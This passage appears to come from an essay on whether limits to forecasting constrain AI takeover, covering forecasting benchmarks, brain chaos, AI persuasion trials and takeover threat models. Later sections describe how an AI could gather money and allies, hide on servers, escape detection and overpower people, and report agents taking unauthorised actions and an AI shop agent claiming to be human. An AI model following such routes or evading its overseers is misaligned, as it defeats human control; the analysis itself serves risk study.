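When Barak and Edelman wrote, language models were poor forecasters. The best models now forecast about as well as top humans, at least over periods of months. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly has a team of AI systems (bots) and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. In the scores below, zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the humans won. The two results for 2026 come from Metaculus and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

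| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gaps in 2026 are too small to distinguish from luck. Individual humans still took the top four places in the summer, ahead of every bot, but in the spring they had taken nine of the top ten. In September 2026, a bot won for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public.

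ForecastBench, a separate test, shows the same rapid change. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

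Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges the problem. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, finds that on questions taken from prediction markets, none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably beaten the market price they were shown. A program that copied the price would have looked just as impressive. The Metaculus results are better evidence of parity, since humans and bots forecast the same questions in the same season and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers.

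Professional forecasters also use language models, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which a GPT-4 assistant made people's forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. The Metaculus contest may therefore be close to the one Barak and Edelman had in mind, between an AI and humans with AI tools. The two sides are roughly tied so far, after two years in which the AI side improved much faster.

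None of this tests forecasts over years. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. A forecaster at Mantic, a company that builds forecasting bots, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement is still better for forecasts over several years, but he bases this on experience, because good bots haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

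### A failure that grows with the horizon

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared forecasts at different horizons directly. They gave about 30 language models the start of a series of numbers and asked for a range of possible later values. One set of series came from American measles records between 1928 and 1962, with 1,339 outbreak seasons. The more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The same reversal appeared when the models forecast the later stages of computer strategy games.

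The more capable models did worse when growth sped up and then stopped abruptly. They detected the growth and raised their high estimates to follow it, so they missed by more when an epidemic peaked. When the series grew in a straight line before it crashed, the more capable models did better, as usual. Telling the models what the numbers measured helped with COVID-19 but not with hyperinflation. On Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation, but still followed the trend and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

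Most tests would miss this failure because they ask yes-or-no questions, which limit the penalty for a wrong forecast. If the question is whether cases will pass 1,000, a forecaster who expects a million is penalized no more than one who expects 2,000 with equal confidence. More capable models do perform better on ordinary tests. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on 1,499 questions about real events over the following months, compared with 0.179 for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash (lower is better).

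Capability stops helping as the horizon grows, but this supports Barak and Edelman less strongly than it first seems to. Their curve has forecasters of every ability converging on the same plateau, whereas here the weaker models were better. The more capable models therefore had not reached the limit of what anyone could predict from the data, but were making a mistake that developers might correct.

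A planner also needs to forecast what would happen if it acted in a certain way, which these contests rarely test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Even a correct answer can mislead a planner about cause and effect. For example, a party may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad, so a bad economy may follow its victory without the party having caused it. Researchers at the institute are now using the strategy game Freeciv to study this, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

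### Unpredictable, or not yet predicted

When forecasters fail, either nobody could have succeeded or nobody has found out how. The failure by itself doesn't show which.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams data on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were barely better than a simple model with four variables chosen by a sociologist.

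This shows that better algorithms did little to improve predictions from those data. It doesn't show that the children's lives were unpredictable, because a few thousand families may be too few to learn from and the surveys may have left out important factors. Some of the researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why prediction had failed. They concluded that we should expect large errors in tasks like this, even with complex algorithms and large datasets, partly because some important events happen after the data end.

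Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to estimate the best accuracy any forecaster could achieve. Their best models explained less than half of the variation in how widely posts spread on Twitter, despite a huge amount of data on users and their past success. They then simulated a similar network, where they knew everything. Near-perfect prediction was possible there only if all the posts were almost equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Small errors in that knowledge greatly reduced the best possible accuracy.

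Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how predictable success is by running the same online music market several times. More than 14,000 people listened to 48 unknown songs and could download the ones they liked. Most joined one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often others in that world had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. One song came first in one world and fortieth in another. A forecaster who knew only the songs and the listeners' tastes could not have predicted the winner in each world, because these were much the same in all of them.

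Social influence made the market hard to predict, but an agent that controlled the download counts could have used that influence to steer the market without predicting which song would become a hit. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the counts, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. Many of those songs then did much better than they otherwise would have, although the very best songs gradually recovered.

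Nobody can rerun history, so estimates of how much forecasts of world events could still improve are rough. Daniel Reeves argues that there is little room for improvement. In 2010 he and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film revenues. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that sport is unusually hard to forecast because leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched. On Metaculus, professionals improve on blind guessing by about three times as much as the markets did on sport.

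Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass top humans at about 70%. He makes three rough guesses at the ceiling, one based on how far chess programs have surpassed human champions. If a prediction market gave even odds on an event that was going to happen, his ideal forecasters would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the guess. He more or less admits that these figures rest on layers of guesswork, but they give some idea of what a large advance might look like.

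The usefulness of a small forecasting edge depends on the plan. A plan that needs ten steps in a row to succeed, each with a 54% chance, works about once in 500 attempts. An agent that makes 1,000 separate bets at even odds, each with a 54% chance of winning, will finish ahead more than 99% of the time. The edge is therefore nearly useless for the boxed AI's chain of events, but it could make a patient investor very rich.

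AI might also learn long-range forecasting more easily than people do. Developers can give a model only the information available at some past date, ask what happened next, and repeat this as often as they like. In principle, a model that had read nothing written after 1950 could practise on fifty-year questions in an afternoon. But it is hard to keep later knowledge out of a model. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims of superhuman forecasting because the systems may have seen the answers, and models can't reliably ignore answers they have seen.

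### When a distant forecast is worth having

*Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) shows that a long-term goal often doesn't need long-term foresight, though Barak and Edelman assume it does. Millner and Heyen study how valuable forecasts at different distances are to a decision-maker who has to keep adapting to a changing environment. Someone who can change course later can use a series of short forecasts in place of a long one. They find that short-range predictability can matter much more than long-range predictability, even when changing course is expensive, the decision-maker cares a lot about the future, and the distant future is very uncertain.

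A simple case shows why. Suppose that a planner wants to stay close to a moving target. In each period it pays the square of its distance from the target, plus c times the square of how far it moves. If it cares about all periods equally, its best move gives a forecast for k periods ahead a weight of λ^k compared with what it knows about the present, where λ is the number below 1 that satisfies

λ + 1/λ = 2 + 1/c

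| Cost of moving (c) | Weight of a forecast 1 period ahead | 5 periods ahead | 10 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 73% | 21% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% | 37% |

When the penalty for moving is ten times the penalty for being off target by the same distance, a forecast for ten periods ahead hardly affects what the planner should do now. Such a forecast matters only when the penalty for moving is extremely large, and it matters most when moving is impossible.

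A company that can drop a failing product next year doesn't need to know what customers will want in 2040, though one building a nuclear power station might. Similarly, an AI seeking power could gather money, allies and computing capacity, which are useful in many possible futures, and decide the details later. It would need accurate forecasts before taking any step it couldn't reverse, such as openly defying the people who could shut it down, but even then it might have to forecast only the next few days or weeks.

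Humans may need to forecast further ahead than a superintelligence does. If people irreversibly hand control of an army or a power grid to an AI system, they are betting on how that system will behave for as long as it runs.

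## Whether individual people can be predicted and steered

People would have to agree to put an AI in charge of an army or a power grid, and many accounts of takeover assume that a superintelligence could talk them into it. AI Impacts doubts this. In one method it considers, a superintelligence would simulate a person's brain, try many remarks on the simulation, and use whichever worked best. If the brain is chaotic, the simulation would soon stop behaving like the real person, and the superintelligence would have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as human manipulators do.

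AI Impacts suspects, but has not proved, that there is a fairly low limit to how persuasive any agent can be. It suggested checking this against the most effective brainwashing humans have managed, but had not yet done so. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that people are obviously easy to manipulate, since plenty of ordinary humans are already good at it. Who is right depends on how chaotic the brain is and whether persuasion needs the kind of prediction that chaos prevents.

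### Chaos from proteins to networks

Random motion among atoms can make a person's behaviour unpredictable only if something amplifies it at every scale in between. If it averages out at any scale, as it does in a computer chip, it has no effect on anything larger. AI Impacts therefore looked for chaos at each scale, relying largely on a 2003 review of the experiments.

The evidence is weakest for proteins. Some animals have molecules that amplify tiny effects. European robins seem to sense the Earth's magnetic field through pairs of electrons in their eyes, and a very weak oscillating field can leave them unable to navigate. Rod cells in the human eye respond to single photons, but the retina doesn't seem to signal the brain until about ten have arrived, so it filters out some of the randomness it detects. AI Impacts knows of no evidence that proteins in the human brain amplify quantum effects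 in a similar way.

Single neurons can be chaotic. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley experimented on a thick nerve fibre from a squid and described its voltage with equations in four variables. Depending on the conditions, the equations produce a steady voltage, regular firing or chaos. Experiments show similar behaviour, although some used electrical or chemical conditions very unlike those in a living animal. One neuron in the spiny lobster works close to the border between regular and chaotic firing, and can switch between them.

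Connecting neurons can create chaos or remove it. In one group of connected cells from guinea pigs, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Other neurons that are chaotic alone become regular when connected in a network.

In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and humans. Below nine flashes a second, every flash produced the same response. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen it became chaotic. This repeated doubling of the period is a well-known route to chaos and would be hard to explain as noise.

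In the second experiment, researchers recorded activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells. This activity is normally chaotic, but a familiar smell switches it to a regular rhythm specific to that smell. AI Impacts interprets these rhythms as unstable periodic orbits, the same kind of cycle that Ott and colleagues stabilised with small pushes. If so, an ordinary sensation can make a chaotic part of the brain predictable. That weakens the argument that chaos prevents manipulation, because a manipulator could produce such sensations without direct access to the brain.

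### Chaos or noise in the whole brain

Researchers study the whole brain with an electroencephalogram (EEG), in which each electrode picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. They can plot the signal against several of its own earlier values to tell chaos from noise. A chaotic system with few variables traces a structured shape, and the signal changes in similar ways for a while after two moments that nearly match. Pure noise spreads through the whole plot, however many earlier values they include.

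Recordings of epileptic seizures show clear chaos, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Recordings of normal brain activity are ambiguous, because some researchers have found signs of chaos in them but others have shown that certain kinds of noise produce the same signs.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of variables. Suppose two moments count as a match if they agree on every variable to within a tenth of its range. With three variables, finding a match takes roughly 1,000 measurements. With ten, it takes about 10 billion, which is nearly four months of recording at 1,000 measurements a second. No brain stays in the same condition for that long.

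Nobody has shown an unbroken chain of amplification from atoms to behaviour. AI Impacts judges that one probably exists in some parts of the brain some of the time, which seems reasonable. Whether the unpredictability comes from chaos or noise may not matter much to a manipulator, because both spoil detailed forecasts.

### How long a copied brain would stay accurate

AI Impacts estimates that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within a second, at least where the brain is chaotic. It bases this on evidence that errors in neurons typically grow severalfold in less than a second. But a forecast can stay useful even after its error has doubled many times. Weather errors double every two or three days, and forecasts stay useful for about ten days.

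If a copy is accurate to one part in a million, its error could double about 20 times before it became too large for the copy to be useful. That would take 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the rate measured in guinea pigs, and 6 to 10 seconds at the rate measured in seizures. The estimate of under a second therefore seems about right for the detailed firing of neurons, but may be too short for slower activity across the whole brain. Either way, the copy would stop being useful long before a conversation ended.

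But a persuader doesn't need that much detail. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, whatever their neurons were doing a second earlier. AI Impacts accepts that much of human behaviour is predictable. The relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, or their chaos may have stable statistics. It also notes that people can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, because human brains are built alike.

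Opinions seem to be among the more predictable things about a person. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, measured people's opinions at the start and end of an experiment. In the control group, the two measurements correlated at 0.94, so the first accounted for about 88% of the variation in the second.

This stability probably protects people from persuasion more than chaos does. A small push would change chaotic opinions a lot, though the persuader couldn't choose the direction. If opinions are stable, a push has little effect, or its effect soon wears off. But stable opinions are easier to plan around, because a persuader can know in advance who already agrees.

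### Trials of AI persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, using 76,977 responses from British adults. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, the leading models shifted people's ratings by roughly 9 to 12 points. Conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

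*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later trial comparing AI with skilled humans, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
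|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

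Persuading a listener doesn't require a model of their brain. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. OpenAI's o3 and human volunteers each tried to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing selected facts. In some rounds the persuader could see what the listener already knew and wanted, and in others the persuader had to find out.

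When the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if it could see this information but no better than chance if it couldn't. Humans did moderately well in both cases. With real people, o3 was more persuasive than the human volunteers, though the difference was statistically clear only when it could see the information. So an AI can be persuasive without being good at working out what a particular person thinks, though newer models may be better at that too.

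AI can also persuade people of false things. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, an AI arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and an AI arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. In a later experiment, telling a model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

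An AI seeking power would need people to act, not just agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI might therefore find it easier to mobilise sympathisers than to convert opponents.

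### Larger models and better-informed ones

Larger models persuade somewhat better. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, another case of logarithmic returns. Later stages of training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The same researchers also tried something like the method that AI Impacts thinks chaos would defeat. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 points for commercial ones. Testing remarks on a simulated listener can therefore help a little, even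 when the simulation is only a statistical summary of how people respond.

The evidence on whether tailoring arguments to a person makes them more persuasive is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had its opponent's age, gender, politics and a few similar facts, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between two humans who lacked such facts. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over humans.

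But Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from tailoring. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people were at first less willing to take advice from a personalised chatbot than from an ordinary one.

The larger trials are probably the better guide, since the result from Salvi and colleagues is imprecise, with a margin of error from 26% to 161%. Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only a sentence or two at each stage, so it couldn't win by presenting many facts, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more. None of these trials gave an AI years of someone's private messages, which could reveal far more than a short survey.

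Manipulation that works on one group may not work on another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The effects differed between countries and between questions about policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

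### One person or a thousand

These trials measure average effects, which can be predictable even when individual responses are not. Suppose a conversation has a 20% chance of getting someone to do something they otherwise wouldn't, which is close to the larger effect on petition signing. An AI that talks to 1,000 people will persuade about 200 of them. If they decide independently, the number will fall between 175 and 225 about 95% of the time, although the AI can't predict which people it will persuade.

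A plan that depends on one particular person would fail four times out of five. If it needed five particular people in a row, it would work about once in 3,000 attempts. But if any one of 20 people would do, it would work almost 99% of the time. Unpredictable individuals are therefore a serious obstacle to the boxed AI's chain of events, but a much smaller one to an AI that can approach many people and use whoever agrees.

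The calculation assumes that one person's refusal doesn't affect the others. But someone who refuses might report the AI and put everyone else on guard. An AI with a secret aim would have to weigh the benefit of each extra conversation against the risk of exposure.

Individual responses also vary widely around the averages. In the first conspiracy experiment, 7% of the people who heard the case for the theory moved towards it by 40 points or more, about three times the average shift. An AI could not count on producing a large change in one chosen person.

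Conversation makes even a single person easier to steer because the AI can adjust to each reply, as in any feedback control. If one argument fails, the AI can try another. By then, the details of the person's brain activity may have become unpredictable hundreds of times over, but the AI can still ask what they think.

### When the conversation stops

A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* found it somewhat comforting that, if chaos in the mind means a manipulator must keep intervening, a retreat in nature would be enough to clear its influence. The commenter applied this only to a weakly superintelligent system, and did not think it would do much to limit an AI bent on destruction.

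The trials partly support the point. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the trial with debaters, they questioned 2,782 people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a shift in moral judgements that lasted at least two weeks.

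The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If 40% of it survived each month, almost none would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained. The comparison is rough because the trials used different models and issues. Still, it suggests that most of the influence wears off without further contact, while a small part may last.

Regular contact could sustain the influence. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of any shift survives to the next month. The total shift would eventually reach about 17 points just after each conversation and fall to about 7 just before the next. Two months after the last conversation, it would be below 3 points.

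Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate like this. People might tire of the arguments or come to trust the AI. In *Tailored to you*, people grew slightly more willing over several sessions to take a chatbot's advice, whether or not it was personalised.

Keeping people talking to an AI is also difficult. For *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) invited Italians to four weekly conversations with an AI. Of the 2,644 who registered, only 814 completed all four. An assistant that people already use every day for work or companionship would not have this problem.

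Other people can also undo the influence. After Costello and colleagues' AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Corrections like this could protect people well, but only after someone notices that they have been misled.

Persuasion can have lasting results even if its effect on the person fades. In the trial with debaters and canvassers, an AI also asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised donations by 21p per person, compared with 7p for professional canvassers. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave, but the charity still had the money from the first round. An AI that needed someone to hand over a password or approve a payment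 would likewise have to persuade them only once.

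## What AI agents have done, and routes to power that need little foresight

Chaos hardly affects a payment once someone approves it. A transfer of £10,000 arrives as £10,000 whatever the weather. People built banks, computers, contracts and factories to behave predictably so that they could make plans without forecasting everything. An AI that acts through these systems can use the same predictability.

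Routes to power therefore differ in how much forecasting they need. The boxed AI's chain of events needs an exact forecast at every step. Gathering money needs only a rough forecast, because it rarely matters whose money the AI gets. To keep control of a computer that someone is trying to switch off, an AI may only need to react faster than that person.

### Systems built to be predictable

A digital circuit represents a 1 by a high voltage and a 0 by a low one, and each component pushes a slightly wrong voltage back to the proper level. Small errors therefore shrink at every step, instead of growing as they would in a chaotic system. Keeping extra copies of each bit protects against larger errors. If each of three copies is wrong once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, a majority vote is wrong only about three times in a million.

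Contracts are also predictable because people keep correcting what goes wrong. If a company orders 10,000 bolts and a machine in the bolt factory breaks, the factory's manager repairs it or buys bolts elsewhere, because the contract gives the manager a reason to. The manager carries out the feedback control, so the customer doesn't need to forecast events inside the factory. An AI with money could buy the same service.

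AI agents have already made deals on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents based on the company's AI model, Claude, traded goods on behalf of employees over an office messaging system, without consulting anyone before closing a deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and used one to decide which goods would really change hands. The agents all represented colleagues, so it is hard to say how they would fare with strangers who wanted to cheat them.

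Engineered systems are predictable only up to a point. Software has bugs, suppliers go bankrupt, and a market can crash even when the computers trading in it are reliable. People also control access to these systems. A bank can freeze an account, and a court can refuse to enforce a contract with a machine. We can't work out from the mathematics of chaos how strong such obstacles would be.

### An AI only has to beat humans

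The limits on forecasting apply to everyone, which suggests the following argument.

1. To gain power, an AI has to do better than the humans who oppose it, and needn't do as well as physics allows.
2. Those humans face the same chaos.
3. The AI can keep several plans open, see which are failing and change them.
4. So limits on long forecasts don't by themselves stop an AI from gaining power.

This seems right, but chaos can help the weaker side by making luck more important. Suppose the result of a contest depends on the gap in ability plus luck, and luck follows a bell curve. If the gap equals one standard deviation of luck, the stronger side wins 84% of the time. If the standard deviation triples and the gap stays the same, the stronger side wins 63% of the time. That is still a high chance of losing to a stronger AI, and an AI that could choose its contests would prefer ones where luck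 mattered less.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. If a plan has ten steps, each of which works 80% of the time, an agent that can't correct failures will complete the plan only 11% of the time. Now suppose the agent notices each failure and can retry without limit, but each failure might alert people, who would then stop the whole plan.

| Chance that a failed attempt alerts people | Chance that the plan succeeds |
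|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 25% | 55% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 11% |

The agent never has to forecast beyond its next step, and its success depends mostly on whether people notice its failures. The table somewhat overstates the agent's chances, because an attempt that failed once may keep failing for the same reason. Keeping several plans open has a similar weakness, since one discovery could end them all if they depend on the same data centre.

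### Karnofsky's takeover, step by step

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives one of the more detailed accounts of a takeover in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He asks what would happen if AI systems turned against humanity, leaving aside why they might. He thinks they could win even if each were only about as capable as a person working remotely, because there could be so many of them. By his illustrative figures, training the first such system takes 10^30 calculations and running it takes 10^14 a second, so the computers used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

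Karnofsky doesn't sort his steps by how much foresight they need, but it is fairly easy to do.

| Step | What the AI systems would need |
|---|---|
| People put AI systems to work throughout the economy because it pays | No forecast, only useful work |
| The systems behave well while they wait for an opportunity | A coarse outcome: some opportunity arises |
| They find security holes and hide what they are doing on a company's servers | Faster reaction: try something, see the result, correct it |
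| They recruit human allies through promises, deception or threats | A coarse outcome: enough people agree |
| Their allies rent servers and buy property, giving them a safe base | A coarse outcome: many places would do |
| The base makes money and builds robots or weapons | A coarse outcome, plus time and materials |
| AI systems around the world join in overpowering humanity | A good short-range forecast and faster reaction |

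No step needs an exact forecast of the distant future. Even the last step, which the systems couldn't undo, needs only a short-range forecast. Karnofsky also says the systems could combine methods. They might hide on a company's servers just long enough to recruit a few people, then use those people to get military equipment.

Limiting AI's access to computers might not prevent this. Karnofsky imagines a world where people allow AI only a small share of the available computers, and describes it with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single system could still break into enough servers to copy itself, then find a few human allies to rent more.

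Chaos does not weaken Karnofsky's account, but his assumption that AI systems belonging to rival companies and governments would work together does. He answers the objection that these systems might keep one another in check by saying that this wouldn't help if they all coordinated against us. That is true, but whether they would coordinate is what is in dispute. He suggests they could do so by opening email accounts, but that would leave a lot of evidence. He expects some warning signs, but compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

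### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested something close to the hacking step. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in a row make it unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this simulation is below about 78%.

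Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. The other Astra model took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI had spent five months building and securing the network.

The models worked by trial and error. They formed a guess about the network, designed an experiment to test it and used the result to choose what to try next. Neither the models nor anyone else could have forecast the whole sequence, but the models didn't need to. This is good evidence that an AI can reach a difficult goal in an engineered system through feedback.

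The test is much weaker evidence about real organisations. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies depend on. Most importantly, the network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, responding to the attack. A 15-hour attack leaves plenty of time for a team that notices an intruder within an hour to interrupt it, but usually not for a team that checks once a week.

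Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. AISI calls the result a floor on what the models can do, and it may well understate their skill. But the models may well succeed less often against people who are watching than they did in the test.

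People were watching during an earlier incident, in July 2026, when agents in 10 of 122 runs of a different test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations online. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff contained the incident within about an hour of finding out.

### Research tasks that take an afternoon

AI systems would also need to do research, whether to build weapons or to improve themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates the share of research tasks that the company's agents finish without help. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%) or writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

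OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they identified. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

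The agents still struggle with planning experiments and judging what is worth trying, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. An agent relying on feedback can't correct a mistake it hasn't noticed. Retrying helps a great deal if the agent can tell which tasks have failed, but hardly at all otherwise.

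None of this shows an AI gathering power for itself. OpenAI's staff choose the tasks, supply the computers and check much of the work. But the median researcher there now uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. That fits the first step of Karnofsky's account, in which people give AI resources because it is useful to do so, without the AI having to scheme.

### An AI that ran a shop

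Running a business takes longer than breaking into a network and involves more people. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's office run by a version of Claude named Claudius. Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop later made a profit with more capable models and better tools, but that people could still manipulate it and it ran into legal trouble.

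Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, then had an agent run a real shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, called Luna and also based on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock, designed the interior and hired staff, but it scheduled nobody for the opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that the founders had to help with the lease and permits.

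After four months the shop had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent for that period came to $30,000, so a good human manager might have lost money too, and the founders hadn't expected a profit. Luna's mistakes were more informative than the loss. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. It answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries", posted an employee's salary where other staff could read it, and offered to send money from an account it didn't have.

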